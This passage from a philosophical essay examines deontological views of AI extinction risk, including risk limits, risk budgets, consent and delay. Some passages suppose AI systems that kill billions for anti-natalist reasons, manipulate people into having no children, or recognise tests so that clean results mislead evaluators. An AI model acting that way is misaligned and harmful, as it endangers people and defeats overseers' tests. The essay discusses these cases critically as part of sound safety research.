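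Riedener argues that this does not excuse developers. A driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to reach a faculty meeting on time does not want to hit anyone, but still fails to take due care. The doctrine permits an unintended harm only if the good is proportionate to the harm and cannot be achieved without it. Riedener thinks humanity could reduce extinction risks while giving up little of the good that dangerous technologies could bring, so taking the full risk is unnecessary. He concludes that avoiding extinction is a perfect negative duty, like the duty not to kill. Giving more to the poor cannot make up for breaching it, and nobody may kill, lie or steal to fulfil it.

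For AI, both conditions are open to dispute. Someone who expects AI to prevent 62 million deaths a year may consider even a large risk proportionate. They may also deny that precautions are only a small burden, since people would die during any delay. The duty may be perfect, but deciding whether a particular release breaches it still requires some weighing of harms and benefits.

Riedener also has to correct Aquinas on probability. Aquinas wrote that consequences that follow an act only "by accident and seldom" do not make it worse. Riedener replies that it is wrong to throw stones off a cliff even if they kill a passer-by only 5% of the time.

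### When a risk wrongs someone

If the stone lands harmlessly, the thrower was still reckless, but it is less clear that he wronged the people below. One view is that he did not, because people have a complaint only if they are actually harmed. Applied to extinction, this view oddly implies that nobody could ever make a valid complaint, because the grounds for one would arise only once everyone was dead.

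John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk can wrong people by taking away their safe options. A trap on a path narrows a walker's choices even if he never steps in it. The argument fits extinction risk well, because people have nowhere to go to escape it.

But if every risk wrongs the people exposed to it, almost everything is forbidden. American roads see about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving, so a ten-mile trip has roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of a fatal crash. If everyone had a right against every risk, a pedestrian could forbid that trip, and people could forbid their neighbours to light a stove.

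The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risks by others, and that a person may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, pedestrians accept some danger from cars and in return can take taxis, receive deliveries and call an ambulance.

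Hansson's rule requires both advantage and fairness. Suppose a chemical plant leaves every household in a town better off, even after allowing for the danger, but one poor district bears nearly all the risk while a rich one takes most of the profit. The plant fails the rule because this division is unfair.

The rule also differs from adding up gains and losses across people. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give each person six more months of life. The expected gain is 99% of six months, or about 5.9 months.

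| Years a person has left | Expected loss | Expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 months | 5.9 months | Better off |
| 40 (the average) | 4.8 months | 5.9 months | Better off |
| 60 | 7.2 months | 5.9 months | Worse off |

A utilitarian who counts only present people would release the system, because the average person gains. Under Hansson's rule, a 20-year-old with 60 years left could object that the release makes her worse off so that older people can live longer.

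A defender of the release might answer that Hansson judges whole systems, not single projects, so the 20-year-old may gain enough from other risky technologies to make up for this one. That argument works for ordinary risks, but if the release causes extinction, it ends the whole system of exchange, and nobody can compensate her later. The risk is also mostly not mutual. Drivers endanger one another, but very few people can expose an AI company's managers to a risk of extinction in return.

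### Prospects beforehand and harm afterwards

When everyone faces the same small chance of death, deontologists disagree about what each person can complain of. Ex ante views, which Frick has defended as a form of contractualism, base a person's complaint on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post views base it on the harm that people eventually suffer.

A hypothetical medicine and a hypothetical AI release each give everyone who survives an extra day of life, and expose each of eight billion people to a one-in-a-million chance of death. Deaths from the medicine are independent, so about 8,000 people will almost certainly die. The AI release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, and otherwise kills nobody. The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases.

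If each person has 40 years left, a one-in-a-million chance of death shortens their expected life by 21 minutes. On an ex ante view, both the medicine and the release are acceptable, because everyone gives up those 21 minutes for almost a full day.

On an ex post view, the medicine looks much worse. Some people will lose 40 years so that others can gain a day each. Contractualists who compare complaints one person at a time think no number of one-day gains can outweigh such a loss.

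The ex post verdict on the AI release depends on how the view treats a harm that will probably never occur. Discounting the complaint by the chance that anyone dies reduces it from 40 years to 21 minutes and makes the release acceptable. Without the discount, the release is forbidden, but so is driving, because some road user will eventually die.

| How the view measures a complaint | Against the medicine | Against the AI release |
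|---|---|---|
| By each person's prospects beforehand | 21 minutes | 21 minutes |
| By the harm to a victim, discounted by the chance that anyone dies | 40 years | 21 minutes |
| By the harm to a victim, without discounting | 40 years | 40 years |

None of these methods implies that extinction is worse than scattered deaths, and the middle one implies that extinction is easier to justify. Most people would think the opposite. A deontologist who wants to treat extinction as the graver wrong has to consider something besides the complaints of individuals, such as Frick's value of humanity.

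The differences matter less at the probabilities many AI researchers give. If the risk is 10%, the average person loses four years of expected life. Even on the ex ante view, the release could then be justified to that person only if success would add more than about four and a half years to their life. For a 20-year-old, it would have to add nearly seven.

### Consent

People can waive many of their rights. A patient who understands the danger may agree to an operation that has a 10% chance of killing her, and the surgeon does not wrong her if she dies. AI companies have no such agreement from the people they put at risk.

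Informed consent would be impossible to get if every person had to agree, as each patient must in medical ethics. Häggström discusses Hansson's objection that a veto for everyone would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. The technological progress that has made societies rich would stop. But Hansson does not think a procedure without a veto should be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

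A veto would also let one person block a project that lowered the risk of extinction, just as it would let one person block a dangerous AI. A dying patient might also refuse consent to a pause that delays her cure. Many deontologists would answer that a pause fails to save her, whereas a release that goes wrong would kill people, and that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save. But this answer does not follow from consent alone, because it relies on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

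Häggström concludes that informed consent in the medical sense does not suit engineering projects that affect a whole society. He proposes democratic consent instead, given through national elections in which AI risk is at the centre of the campaigns and voters are well informed about it. He thinks companies need this mandate even if nobody dies, because advanced AI may disrupt every part of the labour market and change society radically. When he wrote, in August 2025, he saw no elections of this kind and no electorate that well informed.

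Polls give some idea of what voters might say. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Of these, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. In October 2025 the institute also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

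The poll suggests that companies do not have the consent of most Americans to go as fast as they can. But the 64% includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe and people who never would, and the poll does not show what probability of extinction they would tolerate. The sponsor has a position on the issue, which is a reason to look for confirmation from other pollsters. Americans also make up only about 4% of the people at risk.

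A worldwide vote to accept the risk would make the decision more legitimate, but some people could still object that they had not consented. If 60% of eight billion people accepted the risk, 3.2 billion would face it without having agreed, and about two billion people are children under 15, who could not vote. Majorities impose risks on minorities when they raise a speed limit, for example, but few people think a majority may vote to kill a minority. Whether an extinction risk is more like the speed limit or the killing depends mainly on its size and on what the minority gets in return, which Hansson's rule already covers.

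### A crime of endangering humanity

If exposing everyone to extinction violates their rights, the law might punish it. In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposes a new international crime called postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

She defines near extinction as a state in which some mechanism is at work that would wipe out humanity if it continued, whether gradually or all at once. Conduct counts as postericide if it is of a type that creates or worsens such a mechanism. States and large companies would usually be responsible, but international courts try individuals, so prosecutors would need rules for holding leaders to account for what their organisations do.

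The crime resembles drunk driving. A court can convict a driver for being over the alcohol limit without proving that the trip would have hurt anyone, and prosecutors could likewise act before a catastrophe. This would be new in international criminal law, which has no crimes of endangerment and requires intent for all its existing offences. McKinnon wants recklessness to be enough, as it already is for some crimes in national law. She does not want to prosecute ordinary people for their daily emissions, which contribute to climate change but are not wrongful in her view.

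McKinnon bases the law on human security, meaning people's reliable access to safety, food, health and other basic goods. A mechanism driving humanity towards extinction would destroy that security for everyone alive and for people born later, so the crime would have victims of a kind that existing law already recognises. She deliberately does not base the law on the value of humanity or of future generations. She considers it hard to defend the idea that humanity's survival has final value, and doubts that international criminal law could protect such a value anyway.

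Legislators can set an alcohol limit for drivers because accident records show how the danger rises with each drink, but a law on AI would have no such records for extinction. McKinnon adopts three conditions from the philosopher Henry Shue, similar to some precautionary principles, for deciding when a danger is serious enough to act on without knowing its probability. The possible loss must be massive, the cost of prevention must not be excessive, and people must understand how the loss would come about and see that the circumstances for it are building up. Climate change meets the last condition better than AI does, and McKinnon lists AI among the dangers for which there is far less evidence and reliable theory.

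Recklessness raises a further difficulty because, on McKinnon's account, reckless people know that they are imposing an impermissible danger. A company head who publicly gave a 10% chance of extinction could hardly deny knowing about the danger, but one who sincerely dismissed it might escape conviction. The law could therefore give executives a reason not to look into the risk. McKinnon admits a similar weakness, which is that people engaged in such conduct might go to great lengths to hide it, making it more dangerous. She also warns that adding the crime of postericide could make international criminal law more fragile than it already is. She defends making postericide a crime in principle but leaves open whether states should do so now.

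### Deontological theories that permit extinction

A moral theory that forbids harming people does not necessarily protect humanity from extinction. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that several popular forms of deontology permit human extinction or even favour it. He considers what an AI system trained to follow such a theory would do, but most of his arguments also apply to humans.

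Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone to the same degree. This explains why a doctor may not kill one patient to save another. But parents who have a child cause all the pains of that child's life as well as its pleasures. Suppose a life contains 100 units of pleasure and 20 of pain. If harm counts ten times as much as benefit, the pain counts for 200 and outweighs the pleasure, so it would be wrong to create even this happy life. If everyone therefore stopped having children, humanity would die out. The view that it is wrong to have children is known as anti-natalism. The philosopher David Benatar defends it from the bleaker premise that most lives are very bad. D'Alessandro's version requires only that the good in a typical life does not vastly exceed the bad.

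One remedy is to count harm only twice as much as benefit, so that the pain counts for 40 and the life is worth creating. D'Alessandro replies that the closer the weights are to equal, the more the theory resembles utilitarianism.

If it is always wrong to expose people to serious harm without their consent, parents wrong their children, who cannot consent to being born. Anyone who uses that rule against AI companies has to explain why it doesn't also forbid having children. A plausible explanation is that an AI release endangers people who are already alive, whereas a child has no earlier, safer life for the parents to take away.

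Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill extend the asymmetry in what they call the paralysis argument. Driving to a shop slightly changes when other people meet and conceive children, which changes who is born. The driver therefore helps cause every harm in those people's lives and their descendants' lives. Staying at home only allows harms that would have occurred anyway. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, and the benefits do not greatly exceed the harms, people should do as little as possible. Without recommending inaction, Mogensen and MacAskill use the argument to press deontologists to revise their views or accept strong duties towards the distant future.

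D'Alessandro favours Charlotte Unruh's reply to the paralysis argument. She holds that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act, judged beforehand, does not raise anyone's risk of harm. The trip to the shop changes who will suffer, but it does not raise any particular person's risk. Someone who releases a dangerous AI cannot use this reply as a defence, because the release raises the risk to every person alive.

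Anti-natalist arguments also do little to justify a company's risking people's lives. Those arguments are against having children, and most of their defenders, including Benatar, reject killing. D'Alessandro describes an exception, based on some philosophers' view that a person should violate a few rights now if that is the only way to avoid violating many more later. An AI that considered it wrong to create people, and expected humans to make it help create 10²³ of them, might decide to kill ten billion people first. It might also persuade people to stop having children, which D'Alessandro considers a tragedy even if they agreed, because the AI could be far more persuasive than any human. He expects most people who hold these theories to treat such a result as evidence against their version of the theory, but warns that an AI might act on it.

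Deontologists who deny that numbers count face a different problem. John Taurek argued that many deaths are no worse than one, because each person suffers only their own death. Some of his followers would decide whether to save a larger or a smaller group by tossing a coin weighted by the number of people in each. If the options were losing all eight billion people or losing four billion, the coin would be weighted only two to one towards the smaller loss, leaving a one-in-three chance of extinction. Other deontologists add up harms of the same kind, such as deaths, but deny that any number of headaches could outweigh a death. They can say that eight billion deaths are worse than four billion, but this view alone does not let them say that the end of humanity is worse than the deaths it involves.

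## Stating the Extinction Principle so that it can be followed

Almost every moral view in the last few sections condemns an act that is certain to kill everyone against their will. They differ on acts that only might do so. The Extinction Principle forbids those too, whatever the benefits. This general formulation is not any particular author's, but its closest forerunners are two books from around 1980, one about modern technology and the other about nuclear weapons.

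### Jonas and Schell

Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, argued that modern technology had outgrown older systems of ethics. According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, he thought people's power to change the world was growing while their ability to foresee the results was shrinking. He proposed a new moral rule, that people must act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". transnational.live's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023) presents this rule as a reworking of Kant's categorical imperative. Jonas also stated it as a ban on staking "the existence or essence of man as a whole" on an uncertain action.

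The workshop draft *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) quotes Jonas as putting "well-grounded possibilities of disaster", but not "mere fearful fantasies", ahead of equally well-grounded hopes. The word "essence" makes his rule broader than the Extinction Principle. A world in which people survived but machines made all their decisions might violate Jonas's rule.

The American writer Jonathan Schell went further about probability. In *The fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) wrote that the stake in a nuclear war is infinite in human terms, and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that we have "no right to gamble" and that a possible extinction is morally the same as a certain one. He also counted the generations that would never be born as a loss separate from the deaths, using the example of a substance that sterilised everyone but shortened no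 one's life.

### Four versions

The principle can take at least four forms. Let p be the probability that an act causes human extinction.

1. Zero-risk version: an act is wrong if p is above zero.
2. Limit version: an act is wrong if p is above a set limit, such as one in a million.
3. Priority version: avoiding extinction takes priority over all other aims, so no quantity of any other good can make up for it.
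4. Lowest-risk version: people must always choose the option with the lowest total probability of extinction.

Under the zero-risk and limit versions, whether an act is allowed depends on the risk it creates. The lowest-risk version requires comparing all the options, including the dangers of doing nothing.

The priority version is the one people most often assert about AI. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* argues that other efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity dies out. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duties to regulate AI, argues that goals such as medical research "could never be justifiable" if pursuing them unintentionally led to extinction. This is a judgement about the outcome, so a government can't use it to decide whether to allow medical research that carries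 a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction.

### Any risk at all

The zero-risk version forbids crossing a street, because doing so could lead to a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn and some chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. Häggström thinks the chance of this is above 10⁻³⁰. Staying at home could also lead to a catastrophe, so the rule forbids every option and can't help anyone choose between them.

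Schell's infinite stake also makes it impossible to rank risks by their probability. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but they have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if a death is infinitely bad, multiplying its badness by any of these probabilities gives the same infinite result, so the three medicines rank equally. Similarly, an AI release with a 10% chance of causing extinction would be no worse than one with a one-in-a-billion chance, and a developer would have no reason to make its model safer.

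Rendall avoids this by treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss, so that probabilities still matter. He would also apply Jonas's rule only to a few dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change, where we have good reason to think one course is more dangerous than another. Usually, as with Ord and colleagues' pencil, we have no more reason to fear acting than to fear holding back.

This exempts street-crossing from the rule but probably not advanced AI, since MIRI and others describe a specific way in which AI could cause extinction. But the zero-risk version is still too strict. If a translation program had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction in the way MIRI describes, the rule would forbid it, even though the expected number of deaths would be less than 0.01.

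### A limit on each act

At the other extreme, a rule could forbid only acts that are certain to cause extinction. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, objects that a prohibition of this kind would hardly ever apply, because almost nothing has a probability of exactly 100%. A workable limit has to lie between these extremes.

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a difficulty for every limit of this kind. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. Onlookers can save them only by shooting him, but do not know whether he is doing it on purpose. Suppose the onlookers believe that killing an innocent person is always wrong but that shooting a murderer to save his victims is permissible. They might decide to shoot only if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%.

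Suppose a second skier is about to kill ten other people. If each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, the onlookers may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or almost 8%, so they may not shoot both. After shooting one skier, they would have to let the other kill ten people, although the case against that skier is as strong as before.

Huemer showed that the problem affects any theory with a lexical priority, not just rules about killing. In such a theory, one consideration always outweighs another, however much of the other there is. A limit on risk violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". Under this principle, if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, it should be right to do both.

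If the limit on extinction risk is one in a million per act, then 1,000 acts that each carry a risk of 0.9 in a million are all below it. Together, if the risks are independent, they carry a risk of about 0.09%, which is 900 times the limit and amounts to 7.2 million expected deaths. The risks from the 2% releases in the section on risk limits accumulate in the same way, but the limit there already permitted a large risk, whereas this one fails even though it looks strict.

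Rules that require people to act have the opposite problem. Suppose a donor must fund anything that lowers extinction risk by at least one in a million, whatever else the money could do. Two projects would each lower it by 0.9 in a million. If the donor considers them separately, neither qualifies, and the donor may give all the money to a hospital. If the donor considers them together, they lower the risk by 1.8 in a million, and the donor must fund both. Huemer makes this point with two struggling artists, each slightly too unlikely to produce a masterpiece to qualify for support.

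Combinations are often worse than their parts. For example, a driver may have one glass of wine with dinner but not six. This does not answer Huemer, because the sixth glass is permissible only if the driver has not drunk the other five. A defender of risk limits who appeals to such cases has to accept that whether an act is permissible depends on which other risky acts people perform.

### Priority over everything else

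The priority version is incomplete, though it sounds stronger than a limit. It ranks avoiding extinction above everything else, with no rule for cases where extinction is possible but not certain. If any probability of extinction counts, however small, the priority version becomes the lowest-risk version, with other goods used to break ties. If only probabilities above some level count, it becomes the limit version.

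The lowest-risk version has two advantages. It always permits at least one option, and it avoids the skier problem. If A lowers the total risk whether or not people do B, and B lowers it whether or not they do A, then doing both lowers it more than doing either alone.

The drawback of the lowest-risk version is that any difference in the probability of extinction, however small, overrides everything else. Suppose a vaccination programme would save a million lives but raise the chance of extinction by one in 10²⁰. The added risk amounts to less than a ten-billionth of one expected death, but this version would still require us to let the million people die. Nobody could measure such a difference, so in practice the choice would rest on speculation about which option was very slightly safer.

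The rule would also put reducing extinction risk ahead of all other spending. A city would have to keep moving money from pain relief or music to tracking asteroids until the money stopped reducing the risk. If a permanent world dictatorship made extinction slightly less likely, the rule would require the dictatorship too. *On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for an absolute line against extinction risk but makes an exception for this case, allowing some extinction risk to avoid a fate worse than extinction.

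People who call extinction an overriding priority need not accept all this. The Imagining the Digital Future essay says that extinction from AI could be more likely than not. Someone who believes that can put the danger ahead of every other aim without claiming that a one-in-10²⁰ difference in extinction risk should also come first. But then the priority depends on the size of the risk, so it is not absolute.

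### Plans and risk budgets

The simplest way to fix the limit version is to apply the limit to whole plans. A plan to perform all 1,000 acts carries a 0.09% risk, so a limit of one in a million forbids it.

Someone then has to decide where a plan begins and ends. A company that decides on each release only after seeing the last may never have a plan for all of them. If ten companies each make a hundred releases, they have ten separate plans, although everyone on Earth faces the combined risk. But if the plan includes everything humanity will ever do, its total risk will probably exceed any limit strict enough to be useful.

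The LessWrong post draws a drastic conclusion from this accumulation: people must stop accepting extinction risks now. If they accept such risks time and again, humanity will almost certainly die out. They must therefore stop at some point, and anyone who puts off that point can put it off again.

The argument is right about constant risks. At 1% per century, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a hundred centuries. But risks that shrink fast enough do not add up to certainty. If people accept a 1% risk this century and halve it every century after that, the total never reaches 2%. A fixed limit on total risk is as definite as a limit of zero. A commenter on the post adds that success with AI might end the series of risks, if it left humanity safe from later dangers. The author accepts a related exception for AI that convincingly lowers the overall risk.

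To put a fixed total into practice, a public authority can set a risk budget, the highest extinction risk that all AI developers together may create over, say, a century. It then deducts the estimated risk of each release. Adding small risks together is accurate enough, so a budget of one in 10,000 allows ten releases at one in 100,000 each, or one hundred at one in a million.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) suggests something similar for a single decision-maker, whose limit would become stricter with each risk they took. Otherwise they could split one forbidden act into many permitted ones.

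A budget has to count risks that humanity has already survived. If the authority reset the budget after every safe release, the budget would never stop anyone, and developers could carry out all 1,000 acts one at a time. Counting past risks makes the overall limit hold, even if the next act is no more dangerous than the last. This has an odd result, because a release that harmed nobody may leave no danger behind, unlike a driver's first eight glasses of wine, which make the ninth more dangerous partly because they are still in the driver's blood. Two identical releases with identical prospects could then get different verdicts because one came before the budget ran out and the other came after.

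Dividing the budget among companies is harder still. Allocating it first come, first served would reward haste. An authority could instead sell shares, as some governments sell pollution permits. But inspectors can't measure an AI model's extinction risk the way they measure a factory's emissions. The risk is an estimate, which the model's developer has a strong incentive to keep low. If the true risks were ten times the estimates, developers could create ten times the permitted risk while appearing to stay within the budget.

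### Limits that rise with the benefit

A fixed limit allows the same extinction risk for a cure for cancer as for a slightly better chatbot. In Growiec and Prettner's economic model, the tolerable extinction risk increases with the growth that AI would bring, as many people would expect of a sensible limit.

One such rule would permit a release only if it saved ten times as many lives, on average, as it put at risk. This avoids the skier problem, because the benefits of two releases add up along with their risks. If each release passes the test separately, the two also pass it together.

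But the rule then no longer holds "whatever the benefits". It becomes an expected value calculation with a safety margin, so a large enough promised benefit can justify any risk that meets the margin. British nuclear regulation keeps part of the absolute rule by setting a limit on risk and weighing costs against risks only below that limit. An AI rule could do the same, provided that the limit applied to the combined risk. If each release had its own limit, every release could comply while the combined risk kept growing, as in the example of the skiers.

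### Knowing, intending and being reckless

Perhaps the prohibition should concern the state of mind of the person who acts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Huemer asks how sure a court must be to convict someone under this rule. If it has to be certain, it can never punish anyone. If 99% is enough, about ten of every 1,000 people it convicts will be innocent. The judge does not know which ones, but the people who set up the courts know there will be some, so Anscombe's rule seems to condemn any working system of criminal justice.

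A ban on knowingly causing extinction would be too weak rather than too strong. Over many trials, it becomes almost certain that some innocent people will be convicted, but even the 1,000 acts above leave humanity a better than 99.9% chance of surviving. Nobody who performed those acts would know that they were causing extinction, and neither would a developer who estimated the risk at 10%.

A ban on intending extinction would be easy to follow, because people can usually tell what they are trying to do. Huemer considers this defence for other absolute rules. His example is a military pilot who cannot be sure his bombs will miss civilians but may be sure he does not intend to hit them. Huemer replies that people may have unconscious intentions, though a rule about conscious intentions would avoid that problem. The ban would apply to someone who built an AI to destroy humanity, but not to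 an ordinary developer, who has no such intention.

Recklessness is a better fit because it covers people who knowingly take an unjustified risk. But judging whether a risk is unjustified requires either a limit or a balancing of risks and benefits. A ban on recklessness is most useful as an addition to a limit, because it creates a duty to investigate the risk, in line with Häggström's demand for evidence before release. A company with no good evidence about the risk would then be reckless even if the true risk turned out to be zero. This would also close the loophole in McKinnon's proposed crime, which let companies benefit from not investigating.

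### Replies from defenders of absolute rules

Some philosophers think absolute prohibitions can still work under uncertainty if we treat small risks in the right way. Barrington wants developers to train AI systems never to do certain things, such as killing people, whatever good might result, and he proposes a method for these systems to use. For each act, the system multiplies the seriousness of breaking its duty by the probability of breaking it, then rounds the result. If two acts have the same rounded figure, it chooses the one with the better expected consequences.

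Suppose the system rounds to the nearest expected death. A ten-mile drive carries roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of a fatal crash, so it rounds to zero and is permissible if the trip is worthwhile. A one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people does not round to zero, because it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Rounding this way is better than a de minimis rule that ignores any probability below, say, one in 100,000, because that rule would ignore a one-in-a-million risk whether it threatened one person or everybody.

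The method also works better than the lowest-risk version when every option is dangerous. Suppose two options carry nearly the same risk of killing, and the slightly riskier one would cure billions of headaches. Their rounded risks will almost always be equal, so the system may choose the option that cures the headaches.

Rounding still requires a limit, because someone has to choose the unit. If the unit is one death, an extinction risk below one in 16 billion rounds to zero. A thousand acts at one in 20 billion would each round to zero, but together they would cause 400 expected deaths. This is why Barrington suggests tightening the limit as risk accumulates.

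Another problem appears in Barrington's example of Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie aims a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger would kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. If not, it would only frighten her. Ronnie should not pull the trigger in either case. But if he treats a 1% chance of killing one person as zero, the lives he might save count in favour of pulling it. Barrington accepts that this breaks a standard rule of rational choice, but argues that it would not stop the system from pursuing its goals effectively. The example also matters less for AI releases, because its benefit arises only if Ronnie kills Amber, while the benefits of a release mostly come if nobody dies.

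Martin Smith starts from two ideas he credits to Chad Lee-Stronach. The first is to score lives separately from lesser goods, which lets the doctor rank the three medicines, as an infinite score did not. The second is that decision-makers may ignore sufficiently small risks. Smith adds that a risk's smallness should be measured by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable. On this account, an outcome is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. A particular ticket winning a fair lottery is very improbable but not abnormal, because it needs no special explanation.

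This makes the theory stable, because a combination of outcomes is only as normal as the most normal of them. If each of 1,000 disasters is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the occurrence of at least one. For extinction, that stability is a serious drawback, since it allows people to ignore all 1,000 acts together, despite their 7.2 million expected deaths. It is also unclear how the theory would classify a disaster caused by AI, because a dangerous goal might need no special explanation if developers cannot control what goals a system acquires.

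Another defence of absolute rules does not require extinction to be infinitely bad. Barrington points out that if an AI wants to kill millions of people, the AI is much more likely to be faulty than the killing is to be right. Suppose the prior chance of a faulty AI is 1 in 100 and the prior chance that such a killing would be right is 1 in a million. If either would lead the AI to want the killing, the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the AI is faulty. The same reasoning applies to a company whose calculations support risking everybody's lives, especially if it profits from the release.

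Rendall similarly defends Jonas's imperative as a rule, because people who calculated case by case would take such gambles too lightly. A utilitarian could accept this argument. It is a good reason for a firm ceiling on risk, but it does not show that the ceiling should be zero.

The most defensible form of the principle combines several of these repairs. It would apply only where there is a well-grounded account of how an act could cause extinction. It would cap the combined risk, regardless of the benefits, and require developers to show that they were below the cap. People could follow this version, but Schell would not recognise it as his principle, because it allows some gambling with extinction.

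### One release at one in 100,000

Suppose a company has an AI model ready for release, and its residual risk of causing extinction is one in 100,000. Assuming for now that this figure is reliable, the release carries 80,000 expected deaths.

| Rule | Verdict on the release | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-risk version | Forbids it | The risk is above zero, but so is the risk of keeping the model back |
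| Limit of 2% | Permits it | The risk is 2,000 times lower than the limit |
| Limit of one in a million | Forbids it | The risk is ten times the limit |
| Priority version | None yet | It needs a rule for uncertain cases |
| Lowest-risk version | Depends on the alternatives | Only the total risk of extinction counts |
| Shared budget of one in 10,000 | Permits it while enough of the budget remains | It uses up a tenth of the budget |
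| Ten lives saved for each expected death | Permits it if it saves 800,000 lives | Benefits count, with a margin |
| Ban on recklessness | Depends on the evidence | The company must have good grounds for its figure |
| Rounding to the nearest expected death | Forbids it | 80,000 does not round to zero |

The lowest-risk version gives the most surprising results. Suppose that without the model, humanity faces a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction from engineered diseases, and that the model would help prevent them. The rule would require the company to release the model if it lowered that chance by slightly more than 1%, because the total risk would fall. If the reduction were slightly less than 1%, the rule would forbid the release, even if the model would also cure every form of cancer.

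Delay is also an alternative. If another month of testing would reduce the model's risk from 10 in a million to 9 in a million, and waiting added no other danger, the company would have to wait. It would have to keep waiting for as long as more testing reduced the risk at all.

How quickly a shared budget runs out depends heavily on what the rest of the industry does. If five companies each made one such release a year, they would use up a budget of one in 10,000 in two years. Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed a stricter limit of under 0.001% for a whole century, which this one release would reach.

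The rule that requires ten lives saved for each expected death is less strict than it sounds. Because 170,000 people die each day, a model that ended all deaths five days sooner would meet it, but an ordinary commercial model that saved few lives would not.

Whether the company broke a ban on recklessness would depend on how it arrived at its figure of one in 100,000. If the figure came from a careful argument that outsiders had tried and failed to break, the company might not be reckless. If it came from a long run of clean tests on a model that can recognise tests, the company would have no good grounds for it.

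Many AI researchers give far higher figures for the extinction risk from AI as a whole. If one release carried a 10% risk of extinction, its risk would be 10,000 times that in the example and 1,000 times the shared budget. It would also exceed even the 2% limit. Under the lowest-risk version, the company could release the model only if the release reduced extinction risk from other sources by at least as much.

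## Whether a duty to avoid extinction requires halting AI development

Whether a duty to avoid extinction requires halting the development of advanced AI depends on how the risk of halting compares with the risk of going ahead. If halting were safe, the duty would require it, because advanced AI risks extinction. But humanity would still face engineered diseases, nuclear war and asteroids during a halt, and advanced AI might have helped protect against them.

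### Comparing delay with going ahead

Let p be the extinction risk from AI if developers build it now, and p′ the risk if they build it after d more years of safety work. Let r be the amount by which AI, once built, would lower the yearly risk of extinction from everything else. The delay removes p − p′ of the risk from AI. It also leaves people without AI's protection for d years, which adds about d × r. Delay therefore lowers the total risk only if

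p − p′ > d × r.

Suppose a ten-year delay cuts the risk from AI by two percentage points, from 5% to 3%. If r, the risk from other causes, is 0.1% a year, the delay adds one point of risk and is the safer choice. If r is 0.3%, the delay adds three points, and going ahead is safer. The two choices are equally risky when r is 0.2%.

A delay reduces the risk from AI only if people use the time well. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a year's delay would reduce the risk more now than it would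 have in 2023. But a badly designed delay could raise the risk. If companies kept buying chips while a law stopped them from training models, they might advance too quickly for testers to keep up once the law expired.

The value of r is just as open to dispute. AI could increase other risks, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. That could make r negative and strengthen the case for delay further. In his November essay, Amodei describes well-directed AI as one of the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. This is a real benefit if others keep building AI, but a worldwide halt would remove part of the need for it.

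By the same comparison, people should keep delaying for as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk from AI by more than r. If the risk starts at 5%, each year's work removes a tenth of what remains, and r is 0.04%, they should wait about 24 years, until the risk from AI is 0.4%. Someone who also counted deaths from ageing, as Bostrom does, would not wait at all in this example, because the first year removes only half a percentage point of risk.

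A permanent halt would remove the 5% risk from AI, but the other risks would keep adding up. At 0.04% a year, they would reach 5% after 125 years. The lowest-risk version of the Extinction Principle would therefore require people to build AI eventually, unless they found another way to protect themselves, such as better vaccines or fewer nuclear weapons.

### How large the other risks are

Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be unlikely if natural causes often wiped out species like ours. From this record, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated in 2019 that the chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

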